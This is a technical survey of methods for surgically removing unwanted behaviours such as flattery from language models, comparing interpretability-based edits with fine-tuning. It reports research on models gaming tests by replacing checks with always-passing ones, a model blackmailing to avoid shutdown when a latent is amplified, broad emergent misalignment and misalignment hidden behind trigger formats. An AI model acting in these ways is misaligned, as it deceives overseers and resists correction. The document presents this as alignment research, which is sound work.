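An extreme case is the one-dimensional layer of Shi and colleagues, in which h = f₁ − f₂. Any edit of LEACE's form turns h into ah + b, which is uncorrelated with f₁ only if a is zero. The edit therefore replaces every activation with the same constant and erases the second feature too. A nonlinear edit can remove the first feature cleanly even though the two share a dimension. Replacing h with the smaller of h and 0 makes the first readout, ReLU(h), zero on every input and leaves the second, ReLU(−h), unchanged. The side effect in this layer therefore comes from using a linear edit.

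LEACE's guarantee does not extend to nonlinear readouts. Suppose a reading x of the activation is always 0 on plain replies, but on flattering replies it is −1 three quarters of the time and 3 otherwise. Both groups average 0, so if this is the only difference between them, LEACE changes nothing. A neuron that computes ReLU(−x − 0.5) would still be active on three quarters of the flattering replies and on none of the plain ones. Later layers are full of such neurons, so the model may still be able to use a concept that has been hidden from linear classifiers.

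Correlated concepts cause a different problem. Suppose half of all replies are polite, and 80% of polite replies are flattering, compared with 20% of the rest. LEACE has to give flattering and plain replies the same average activation. Because most flattering replies are polite and most plain ones are not, the averages can match only if the edit also removes the average difference between polite and impolite replies, or if flattering and plain replies still differ within at least one of those groups. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* is about the second kind of failure, which is a form of leakage. A variant of LEACE called SPLINCE preserves the correlation between the activations and a second label, such as politeness, so by the same arithmetic it must leave some flattery readable within the groups.

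LEACE needs no special training of the model, so developers can use it on a fault they find after training. They still need labelled examples that cover every form of flattery, because the edit is calculated only from the averages and covariances of the model's activations on those examples.

### Choosing latents by what they connect to

Developers who work from a dictionary must pick a latent, and latents with similar descriptions can have very different effects. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, asked a model for the colour of grass and examined two latents from a cross-layer transcoder. Both were active on the word "green" and promoted green-related words. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

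The two latents fed different latents in later layers. The one that could be suppressed without changing the answer about grass fed latents for hexadecimal colour codes. When the prompt asked for the hex value of green, suppressing it changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue. The other fed latents for naming colours, including one for saying "green". A patch meant to remove "green" everywhere would therefore have to suppress both, and a developer who tested only questions about grass would miss the one linked to hex codes.

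To see whether such connections help in general, Goel and colleagues collected ten groups of three to five similar latents. In each group, only one latent changed the model's answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the latents from most to least likely to be the one, and scored it as

ranking error = (place given to the right latent − 1) / (number of latents − 1)

A perfect ranking scores 0 and a random one scores 0.5 on average.

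| Information about each latent | Ranking error |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the output words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its later connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The usual descriptions were barely better than guessing, so picking a latent by its label is risky. But the improvement is also small, and would move the right latent's average rank in a group of four from 2.4 to 2.1.

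The method also helped with a behaviour closer to what a patch might target. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally refuses to blackmail anyone in a test where doing so could prevent its shutdown. Of several latents related to desperation, only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation, and only that one led to blackmail when the researchers amplified it. Goel and colleagues did not measure what else these edits changed, so the results are evidence about whether an edit reaches its target but not about its side effects.

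### Connections that serve no purpose

Even with perfect features, some connections between them would be accidental. If a matrix W acts on a feature with direction wᵢ, and later layers read another feature along rⱼ, the strength of the connection is rⱼ · (Wwᵢ). Researchers call this a virtual weight because it is computed from the model's parameters rather than being one of them. There are usually far more pairs of features than parameters, so training cannot set every virtual weight separately.

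Olah and colleagues call weights that do not help the model "interference weights". In their more realistic toy model, which had 128 features in 16 dimensions, these overlapped in size with the useful weights, so they could not simply ignore all small weights. Training a second model from a different random start can help distinguish the two, since useful weights tend to recur and interference weights do not, but this is hardly practical for a large model.

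Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found the same thing in a trained one-layer transformer, whose 2.9 million parameters they expanded into about 331 million virtual weights. On the direct path from input to output, the largest weight from the token "IN" favoured "utions" as the next token. Because "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text, the connection worsened any prediction it affected.

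They then measured how much each weight affected the output. Removing the 70% with the least effect raised the loss by only 0.01 nats (the usual unit of prediction error), and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. Nearly all the weights with the largest effects were helpful. An editor looking for the main cause of a behaviour can therefore filter out much of the interference. But about half of a random sample of weights helped at least slightly on average, so the model did not reduce to a few clean connections.

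Changing a connection is harder than finding it. As Turner and colleagues point out, removing one virtual weight has no counterpart as an edit to the original parameters. Suppose an editor wants to weaken the connection from flattery (i) to praise (j) by an amount c, and so subtracts c·rⱼwᵢᵀ from W. If all the directions have length one, the connection from any other feature k to any other reading l also falls, by

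c(rₗ · rⱼ)(wₖ · wᵢ).

An edit that reduces flattery's connection to praise by c also changes other connections. If politeness has a cosine of 0.4 with flattery, its connection to praise falls by 0.4c. If the reading direction for thanks also has a cosine of 0.4 with the one for praise, the connection from politeness to thanks falls by 0.16c. When both cosines are 1/64, the typical size in a layer of 4,096 dimensions, the change is only c/4,096. Editing a connection is therefore more local than steering along a direction, because most of the unintended changes scale with the product of two overlaps, but it still affects features whose directions are close to the edited ones.

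### Splitting the weights themselves

Parameter decomposition looks for a network's parts in its weights instead of its activations. The first method of this kind was expensive and sensitive to its settings. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made it more scalable, and Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended it to a small but complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The method writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces and a remainder:

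W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + … + Δ

Each piece has the form uvᵀ, the same as the simplest weight edit, so deleting a piece is itself a simple edit. The matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, so the method can represent computations on features in superposition.

A second network estimates each piece's importance at each token, from 0 to 1. Training keeps Δ small and penalises total importance, so that as few pieces as possible count as important at any one token. It also requires the model's output to stay the same when any combination of unimportant pieces is wholly or partly removed. The 2025 version tests random combinations, while the 2026 version uses a much stricter test that searches for the combination that damages the output most.

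This last requirement is close to what a surgical patch needs. If a piece were important only on flattering text, deleting it should not affect the model's behaviour on other text, because training would already have penalised any damage there. Reconstructing activations well, as an SAE does, does not ensure this. But a piece that the model uses for both flattery and consolation would be important on both kinds of text, so deleting it would still harm consolation.

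Bushnaq and colleagues report less feature splitting with their method than with transcoders. They also rewrote by hand the part of the model's computation that predicts emoticons, and the edit had predictable effects. They call this a proof of concept, and predicting emoticons is a much narrower target than flattery. Because the method works on models that are already trained, it could help with a fault found late if it scales to larger models.

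Olah and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about whether weights in superposition add up in this way at all. Suppose a network stores two features in opposite directions along one dimension and has to double both of them. A single weight of 2 doubles both. Decomposition could treat that weight as one piece, but deleting it would affect both features, because no part of it doubles only the first. In less tidy arrangements, the features share a weight only partly, and each would work best with a different value. Turner and colleagues also expect interference between the pieces in successive layers, much like the interference between features.

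### Training with fewer connections

Developers could instead train a network with fewer shared connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by setting all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron had only a few input and output connections, which made the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

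The models learned to predict Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit that could still do the task when they fixed everything else at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with the same overall prediction error. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

One circuit determines whether the model closes a string with a single or a double quotation mark. The task uses nine of the 41 connections between the circuit's main components and the rest of the network. Deleting these components would cut all 41, whereas cutting only the nine would leave the other 32 intact. Even the nine might serve other purposes, since only some of the components had a single meaning across all the training text.

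The circuits were also good enough to predict failures, which is necessary for vouching for a patch. A circuit for closing nested lists calculates nesting depth by averaging a signal over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a long list would dilute the average, and found that long lists did cause errors, both in the complete model and in ordinary models of similar ability.

Training this way does not require anyone to know the fault in advance, but Gao and colleagues call the models "extremely inefficient to train and deploy" and doubt that they will ever reach frontier ability. They had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. For an existing model, they suggest training a sparse one alongside it, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations at every layer, though their results with bridges are preliminary.

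Sparsity doesn't guarantee that weights are easy to interpret, either. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) found that 12% to 31% of the weights in such a model had a single short description. Turner and colleagues cite a replication by Drori in which small, easily interpreted circuits could still misrepresent what the model was computing.

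### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Gradient routing lets developers choose which part of a network learns something. Ordinary training uses each example to update all the parameters. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) block some of those updates in *Gradient Routing*, so that examples of an unwanted subject mainly change a reserved part of the network. They delete that part after training.

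The method can capture more than the examples it routes. In one model, Cloud and colleagues routed only the token "California" to a single coordinate of the residual stream, and after training, the output directions for "Sacramento" and "Oregon" also lined up with that coordinate. They call this effect absorption. Once the reserved part of the network has learned something useful for a subject, it also helps to predict related text that nobody labelled, so the rest of the network is less likely to learn the same thing.

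Their largest test was on a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the deletion alone was not local. They then briefly retrained the model on web text and tried to restore the biology knowledge by training on two examples. After this, the loss was 0.18 above its original level on the biology text and 0.03 above it on web text. The knowledge was therefore concentrated in the reserved neurons, but the rest of the model had come to depend on them too.

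In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) largely fixed this dependence with selective gradient masking. When the model trains on text labelled as biology, only the reserved parameters change. When it trains on text labelled as something else, the method sets the reserved parameters to zero, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. Unlabelled text updates all the parameters as usual.

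They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer for biology. They compared it with models that never saw the biology articles (weak filtering) and models that never saw medicine, chemistry or environmental science either (strict filtering). Deleting the reserved part left the model worse at biology than either kind of filtering did. On the three neighbouring subjects, it did better than strict filtering and worse than weak filtering, so it kept some closely related knowledge, the kind that overlap puts most at risk. The method also slightly raised the loss on general knowledge, by about as much as training with 5% less compute would.

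To test whether the biology was really gone, they trained each model on biology again until it matched a model that had learned the subject normally. They included RMU, a method that retrains a finished model to disrupt its knowledge of a subject:

| Method | Biology tokens needed to relearn |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Weak filtering | 85 million |
| Strict filtering | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

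Labels do not have to be complete. In smaller models trained on English and Spanish stories, where the aim was to remove the Spanish, the researchers left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled. From those 144 million unlabelled tokens, the rest of the model learned only as much Spanish as it would normally have learned from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% as many. This proportion fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

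### Results at larger scale

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to models with up to 5 billion parameters. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module to each layer for every subject developers may want to remove. They compared it with training a separate model on filtered data for each combination of subjects they wanted to keep.

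The main measure, the compute ratio, is the fraction of its training that an ordinary model needs to predict a subject as well as the tested model does. In a test with children's stories, GRAM scored 0.94 on the general stories and 0.95 on the topics it was meant to keep, while filtering scored 0.96 on both. On one removed topic, stories about deadlines, GRAM scored 0.61 and filtering 0.65. Even a model that has never seen such stories can predict them fairly well because it learns most of the necessary language from other stories, so a patch cannot be expected to remove more than filtering would.

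In models with 800 million parameters, the removable subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. GRAM removed these subjects and retained other knowledge nearly as well as filtering did. It also resisted retraining on about half a million tokens meant to restore the removed subjects, while an unlearning method applied after training mostly failed that test. When only half the data had labels, GRAM's score on removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering. GRAM needed one training run instead of five to serve five combinations of subjects, with at most 10% more active parameters in the MLP layers.

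GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and both methods removed subjects more thoroughly as models grew. The two largest sizes had only one run each, and the 5-billion-parameter model kept virology unexpectedly well, which Roland and colleagues attribute to their settings. They do not know how later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, would affect the separation. They also warn that perhaps no method can separate abilities that overlap substantially. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, says it has not used GRAM in any production model and may never do so.

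### Faults found after pretraining

GRAM would not help developers who discover flattery in a finished model, because they would have to pretrain it again. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) apply routing at a later stage that takes less compute. They freeze a pretrained model and add two sets of new neurons to every layer, one to keep and one to delete. During reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards, a monitor flags some of the bad behaviour. Flagged examples update only the neurons marked for deletion, and all other examples update both sets.

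They tested this on Qwen3-8B with arithmetic puzzles that the model could solve honestly or by cheating. For example, it could replace the test of its answer with one that always passes, or delete the rule that it must use each number once. The monitor could detect only the fake tests. When the researchers penalised flagged answers, the model stopped faking tests and instead deleted the rule in about 26% of its answers. With routing, it faked up to 38% of its tests during training, but cheating of every kind almost disappeared once they deleted the marked neurons. The share of puzzles the model solved was 16 percentage points higher than before the training. When they deleted the same neurons without first routing any updates, it still cheated about 22% of the time.

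In a larger experiment, Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on recorded coding sessions, half of which contained cheating, and then explicitly told it to cheat on 99 new tasks. The routed model never cheated, while the original model and one trained only on honest sessions each cheated about 30% of the time. This is strong removal, but they point out that the model was disobeying its instructions, which may be a side effect that a developer does not want. Without the instruction to cheat, nearly all the methods led to little cheating, so the experiment could not clearly show which worked better. It also used only one training run per method.

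Routing at this stage can also discard useful skills if the model learns them in the neurons marked for deletion, and Ward and colleagues often saw lower performance on the main task with routing than with penalties. If a chatbot had picked up flattery during reinforcement learning, its developers could repeat that stage with a monitor for flattery. But if the flattery was already in the frozen model, routing would give them no part to delete.

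*Learn to be Unlearned* (2026) tries to prepare a model for removals that nobody has planned. It clusters the training data by meaning, without labels, and uses gradient routing with separate blocks of parameters so that different examples share fewer parameters. This suits a subject such as virology, whose texts resemble one another. But flattery can occur in a text about anything, so clustering by meaning could leave it spread over many blocks.

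## Is retraining any less leaky than editing?

A developer who gives up on surgically patching a chatbot's flattery would usually turn to fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning changes the same overlapping representations, so proponents of editing can reply that a patch only has to leak less than fine-tuning would. There is good evidence that narrow fine-tuning can have very broad side effects, but much less evidence that an edit with the same effect on its target would do less damage.

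### Insecure code

The best-known example, which Betley, Warncke and colleagues first reported in 2025, appears in their 2026 paper *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar requests, as intended, but it also gave violent advice and asserted that AI should enslave humans. On a set of questions unrelated to coding, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none before the training. The figure was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

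Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class. An association between insecure code and malice therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the intent that the answers seem to imply.

Emergent misalignment is an imperfect test of the comparative reply, because a developer fixing a fault trains on good answers rather than bad ones. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on correct and incorrect versions of the same kinds of advice, and only the incorrect versions caused broad misalignment. But in their work at OpenAI, harmless data also had harmful side effects. One internal version of GPT-4o, trained to answer every request, sometimes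 recommended suicide to users unprompted, and fine-tuning it on benign human-written text made this more common. The ordinary GPT-4o became mildly misaligned and slightly incoherent after five to ten training steps on such text.

### The gradient argument

Minegishi and coauthors, in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (2026), blame superposition. They argue that training which strengthens one feature also strengthens its neighbours. A single layer is enough to illustrate why. Suppose the layer computes h = Wx, and a training example rewards a higher reading of feature i, which is wᵢ · h. One gradient step of size η adds ηwᵢxᵀ to W. On another input x′, the reading of feature j then changes by

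η(x · x′)(wⱼ · wᵢ).

The first factor is the similarity between the new input and the training example. The second is the overlap that makes steering leak. Over many steps, training could correct the change in feature j, but only if the change made the model worse at predicting the training data. For example, training on insecure code would not correct a model that became slightly more malicious in conversations about marriage, because nothing in the dataset penalises that.

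They tested the idea on three sizes of Gemma 2, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. Latents for harmful behaviour were closer to latents associated with data that causes misalignment than to those associated with other data. They then removed the training examples closest to the toxic latents, which cut misaligned outputs by about a third, from 87 to 57. Removing examples at random had much less effect. Using a language model to judge which examples to remove worked about as well as this geometric filter, or slightly worse.

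Because the filter matches the judge, it is weak evidence for the geometric explanation. The examples closest to toxic latents are probably also the ones that look most harmful to a reader, so removing them should help whether or not superposition is the cause. Closeness is also ambiguous, since two latents can be close because they share a meaning.

Other researchers have found evidence for the importance of the first factor, similarity between inputs. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, fine-tuned six models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, in 12 combinations. Before the training, they recorded each model's activations on the training prompts and on 822 test prompts. The further a test prompt was from the average training prompt, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation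 of −0.73. In the original models the correlation was close to zero. (The figure is somewhat flattering, because they averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time and reported the best layer for each model.)

They also changed the format of datasets while keeping the content. Turning medical advice into code, or insecure code into advice, reduced the rate of misalignment by 52.5% on average. Such a large drop would not be expected if the model learned only from the content that it is malicious. But neither result measures overlap between feature directions, so both are compatible with a network that has no superposition.

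### Persona latents

Wang and colleagues propose that fine-tuning strengthens a character the model has already learned. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on a middle layer of GPT-4o and used 44 test prompts to compare the latents' activity before and after the harmful fine-tuning. They then steered with each of the 1,000 latents whose activity had risen most. For the promising ones, they steered as strongly as they could while keeping incoherent answers at or below 10%. This left ten latents that could make the original model misaligned and, when steered in the opposite direction, suppress misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

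The most powerful of the ten latents was active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and they named it the "toxic persona" latent. The change in its activity separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in their main comparison. Several others were related to sarcasm. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar latents in four openly released models. Steering aligned models with one latent at a time produced misalignment rates of up to 62%, and steering misaligned models the same way brought them almost back to normal.

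If this account is right, the leak comes mainly from a shared feature. A villain would write insecure code without a warning and also give cruel advice, so strengthening a villain feature helps the model fit the training data and changes its advice as well. This could happen even if all feature directions were perpendicular to one another. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this account by identifying the relevant directions before any harmful fine-tuning and comparing them with random ones. The comparative reply in defense of editing requires only that training leaks, whatever the cause. But a critic who thinks superposition makes edits leak can't assume that it explains this case.

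Even so, the same few latents would not make a complete patch. Steering with the toxic persona latent led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, though steering with a sarcasm latent could produce those errors. No fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour matched that of any single latent.

It is also unclear whether one direction would work for different training data. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* reports that different narrow tasks change the weights in similar directions. Li, Dai and colleagues found similar directions in activations only among datasets with a similar format. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the misalignment directions from medical and financial advice had an average cosine of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a cosine of −0.04. Ablating the insecure-code direction in the model trained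 on medical advice increased its misalignment.

### Reversing the damage with more training

Training may leak widely, but a little further training can undo much of the visible damage. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model they had trained on insecure code and trained it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each, after which only 0.1% of its answers were still misaligned. The same amount of training on correct health advice left 0.5% misaligned. However, the model retrained on health advice was more likely than the one retrained on secure code to keep writing insecure code, so it had lost the broader misalignment more thoroughly than the habit it was originally trained into. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to their original levels after 180 steps.

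The speed of this recovery may depend on accidental properties of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B alternately on bad and good financial advice. At first, 40 examples of good advice seemed to fix the model, and another round of bad advice did not bring the misalignment back. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once the lengths matched, bad advice could misalign the model again. Rao and colleagues conclude that most of the rapid recovery was an artefact of length, although their experiments are better evidence that the recovery did not last than that it was slow.

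Retraining can also hide a fault instead of removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. Its answers to the standard questions were then almost never misaligned. When they asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembles the original training data, the rate was about ten times higher. That rate was still only 0.41%, so the retraining had removed most of the fault even there.

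Mixing good examples in with the bad ones hid much more of the misalignment. When a fifth of the training data was insecure code and the rest was ordinary conversation, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time with the Python format. GPT-4.1 models trained to write insecure code for teaching purposes, one of the original controls, seemed harmless until the prompt said that the answer was for a class. With that cue, 7.1% of their answers were misaligned.

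These are incomplete removals, in the terms used for patches. A developer who tests only the most familiar cases will miss them, as with absorption in sparse autoencoders.

### Using features to guide training

Developers can combine the two approaches by using internal features to restrict what training changes. Casademunt and coauthors' concept ablation fine-tuning (2025) removes unwanted directions from the activations during training. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, leave the directions in place but penalise the model for strengthening them. They chose 20 latents in Llama-3.1-8B by a procedure much like OpenAI's and added a penalty to the usual training loss:

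total loss = task loss + λ · average of Σᵢ ReLU(zᵢ − zᵢ⁰)²

Here zᵢ is a latent's current value and zᵢ⁰ is its value in the original model on the same text. The penalty is zero unless training pushes the latent above its original value. (For latents whose activity falls as a model becomes misaligned, the two values change places.)

The test was demanding because the model was supposed to learn to give bad financial advice without becoming misaligned in general. With no penalty, 40% of its answers to unrelated prompts were misaligned. With λ = 1,000, the rate was 21%, and the model learned the bad advice about as well as it did without the penalty. With λ = 100,000, the rate was 2.8%, but 12% of answers were incoherent. Freezing the layers after the one with the penalty worked better, reducing misalignment from 38% to 3% while keeping incoherence near its original level.

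The 20 latents also worked on six other subjects, including code with security flaws. At λ = 13,000, the penalty cut misalignment by 93% on average, raised incoherence by 2.7 percentage points and reduced performance on the intended task by 4%. This seems to conflict with Li, Dai and colleagues' finding that directions do not transfer between advice and code. However, the two teams used different models, and 20 latents can cover more than one direction.

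When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, the misalignment gradually returned, even when they froze the later layers. Replacing the activations at the penalised layer with those of the original model removed the misalignment, so the signal was already present by that layer. They then found new latents there that could steer misalignment, and penalising those as well kept it lower. Training had apparently found other directions with much the same effect. A fixed list of latents may therefore be enough for a short round of training but not for a long one.

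### Compensating for side effects

Skeptics have a good answer to the comparison with retraining. Training can adjust many parameters at once, so it can optimise against every side effect that somebody measures, whereas someone editing along a single direction can choose only the size of the change.

Suppose a model reads flattery along r₁ = (1, 0) and politeness along r₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Steering by (−10, 0) lowers flattery by 10 and politeness by 6. Training that penalised both flattery and a drop in politeness could instead learn the shift (−10, 7.5), which lowers flattery by the same amount but leaves politeness unchanged, since −6 + 6 = 0.

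However, optimising against measured side effects can create unmeasured ones. If the model reads sadness along (0, 1) and nobody has measured it, steering leaves sadness unchanged, while the compensated shift raises it by 7.5. Ward and colleagues saw something similar when they penalised one kind of cheating and their model began cheating in another way.

An edit doesn't have to follow a single direction either. LEACE and null-space editing calculate a change that takes other features or facts into account, and an editor who knew r₁ and r₂ could apply (−10, 7.5) directly. The rejoinder is strongest against steering with one latent. Against edits in general, it reduces to the claim that training can find the right compensation without anyone knowing what the model reads along each direction.

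Proponents answer that an edit is easier to inspect and undo. Yang and colleagues point out that steering leaves the model's weights unchanged and has an adjustable strength, so a developer who finds a problem can weaken the steering or switch it off. But this isn't much of an advantage over fine-tuning, because a developer can keep a copy of the old weights, and LoRA stores its changes in a separate adapter that is just as easy to remove. In one of their setups, Rao and colleagues used a rank-one adapter, which has the same form, uvᵀ, as the simplest weight edit. It still made the model broadly misaligned, so keeping a change small and removable does not keep its effects local.

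Editing's main advantage over retraining is that it is easier to inspect. A developer can look at the texts that activate a latent before editing it, whereas retraining makes thousands of small weight changes that have no obvious description. But developers can also use the same latents to inspect training. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the toxic persona latent became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though the usual test still found no misalignment.

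### Comparisons at equal effect

To find out whether editing leaks less than retraining, researchers have to compare them when both have changed the target by the same amount. Otherwise the weaker method may seem to leak less only because it changed the target less. Wang and colleagues limited incoherence for steering but reported retraining by the number of steps, so their results do not show which method does less harm for the same reduction in misalignment.

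In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) did hold the target roughly equal, but they compared training runs only with each other, not with edits. They varied the learning schedule for one narrow task, hoping that some runs would learn it without the broad misalignment. Among runs with a similar or lower training loss, they found no strong ones that were better aligned. Changing the learning schedule is evidently not enough to make ordinary training find the narrow solution.

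Ustaomeroglu and Qu came closer to comparing editing with training. They varied the strength of several methods and plotted the reduction in misalignment against performance on the intended task. One method steered the finished model. Another, KL regularisation, penalised changes in the model's output probabilities during training. At similar levels of task performance, BLOCK-EM reduced misalignment more than either. This favours training over editing afterwards, but BLOCK-EM depended on latents, so the result is hardly evidence against interpretability.

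Yang and colleagues also plot effect against side effects, which allows comparisons at equal strength. Their baselines include prompting, LoRA and full fine-tuning. To save computation, they tested full fine-tuning on only 20 concepts, compared with 50 or 500 for the other methods. They did not test removing a concept.

The most direct comparison for removal is still Farrell and coauthors' attempt to make small chatbots forget hazardous biology. Editing several latents did at least as much damage elsewhere as retraining did. That result concerns knowledge in one field, which multiple-choice questions can test. An equivalent experiment on a habit such as flattery would have to reduce the flattery equally by both methods, then check politeness, deserved praise and the many other behaviours that either method might disturb.
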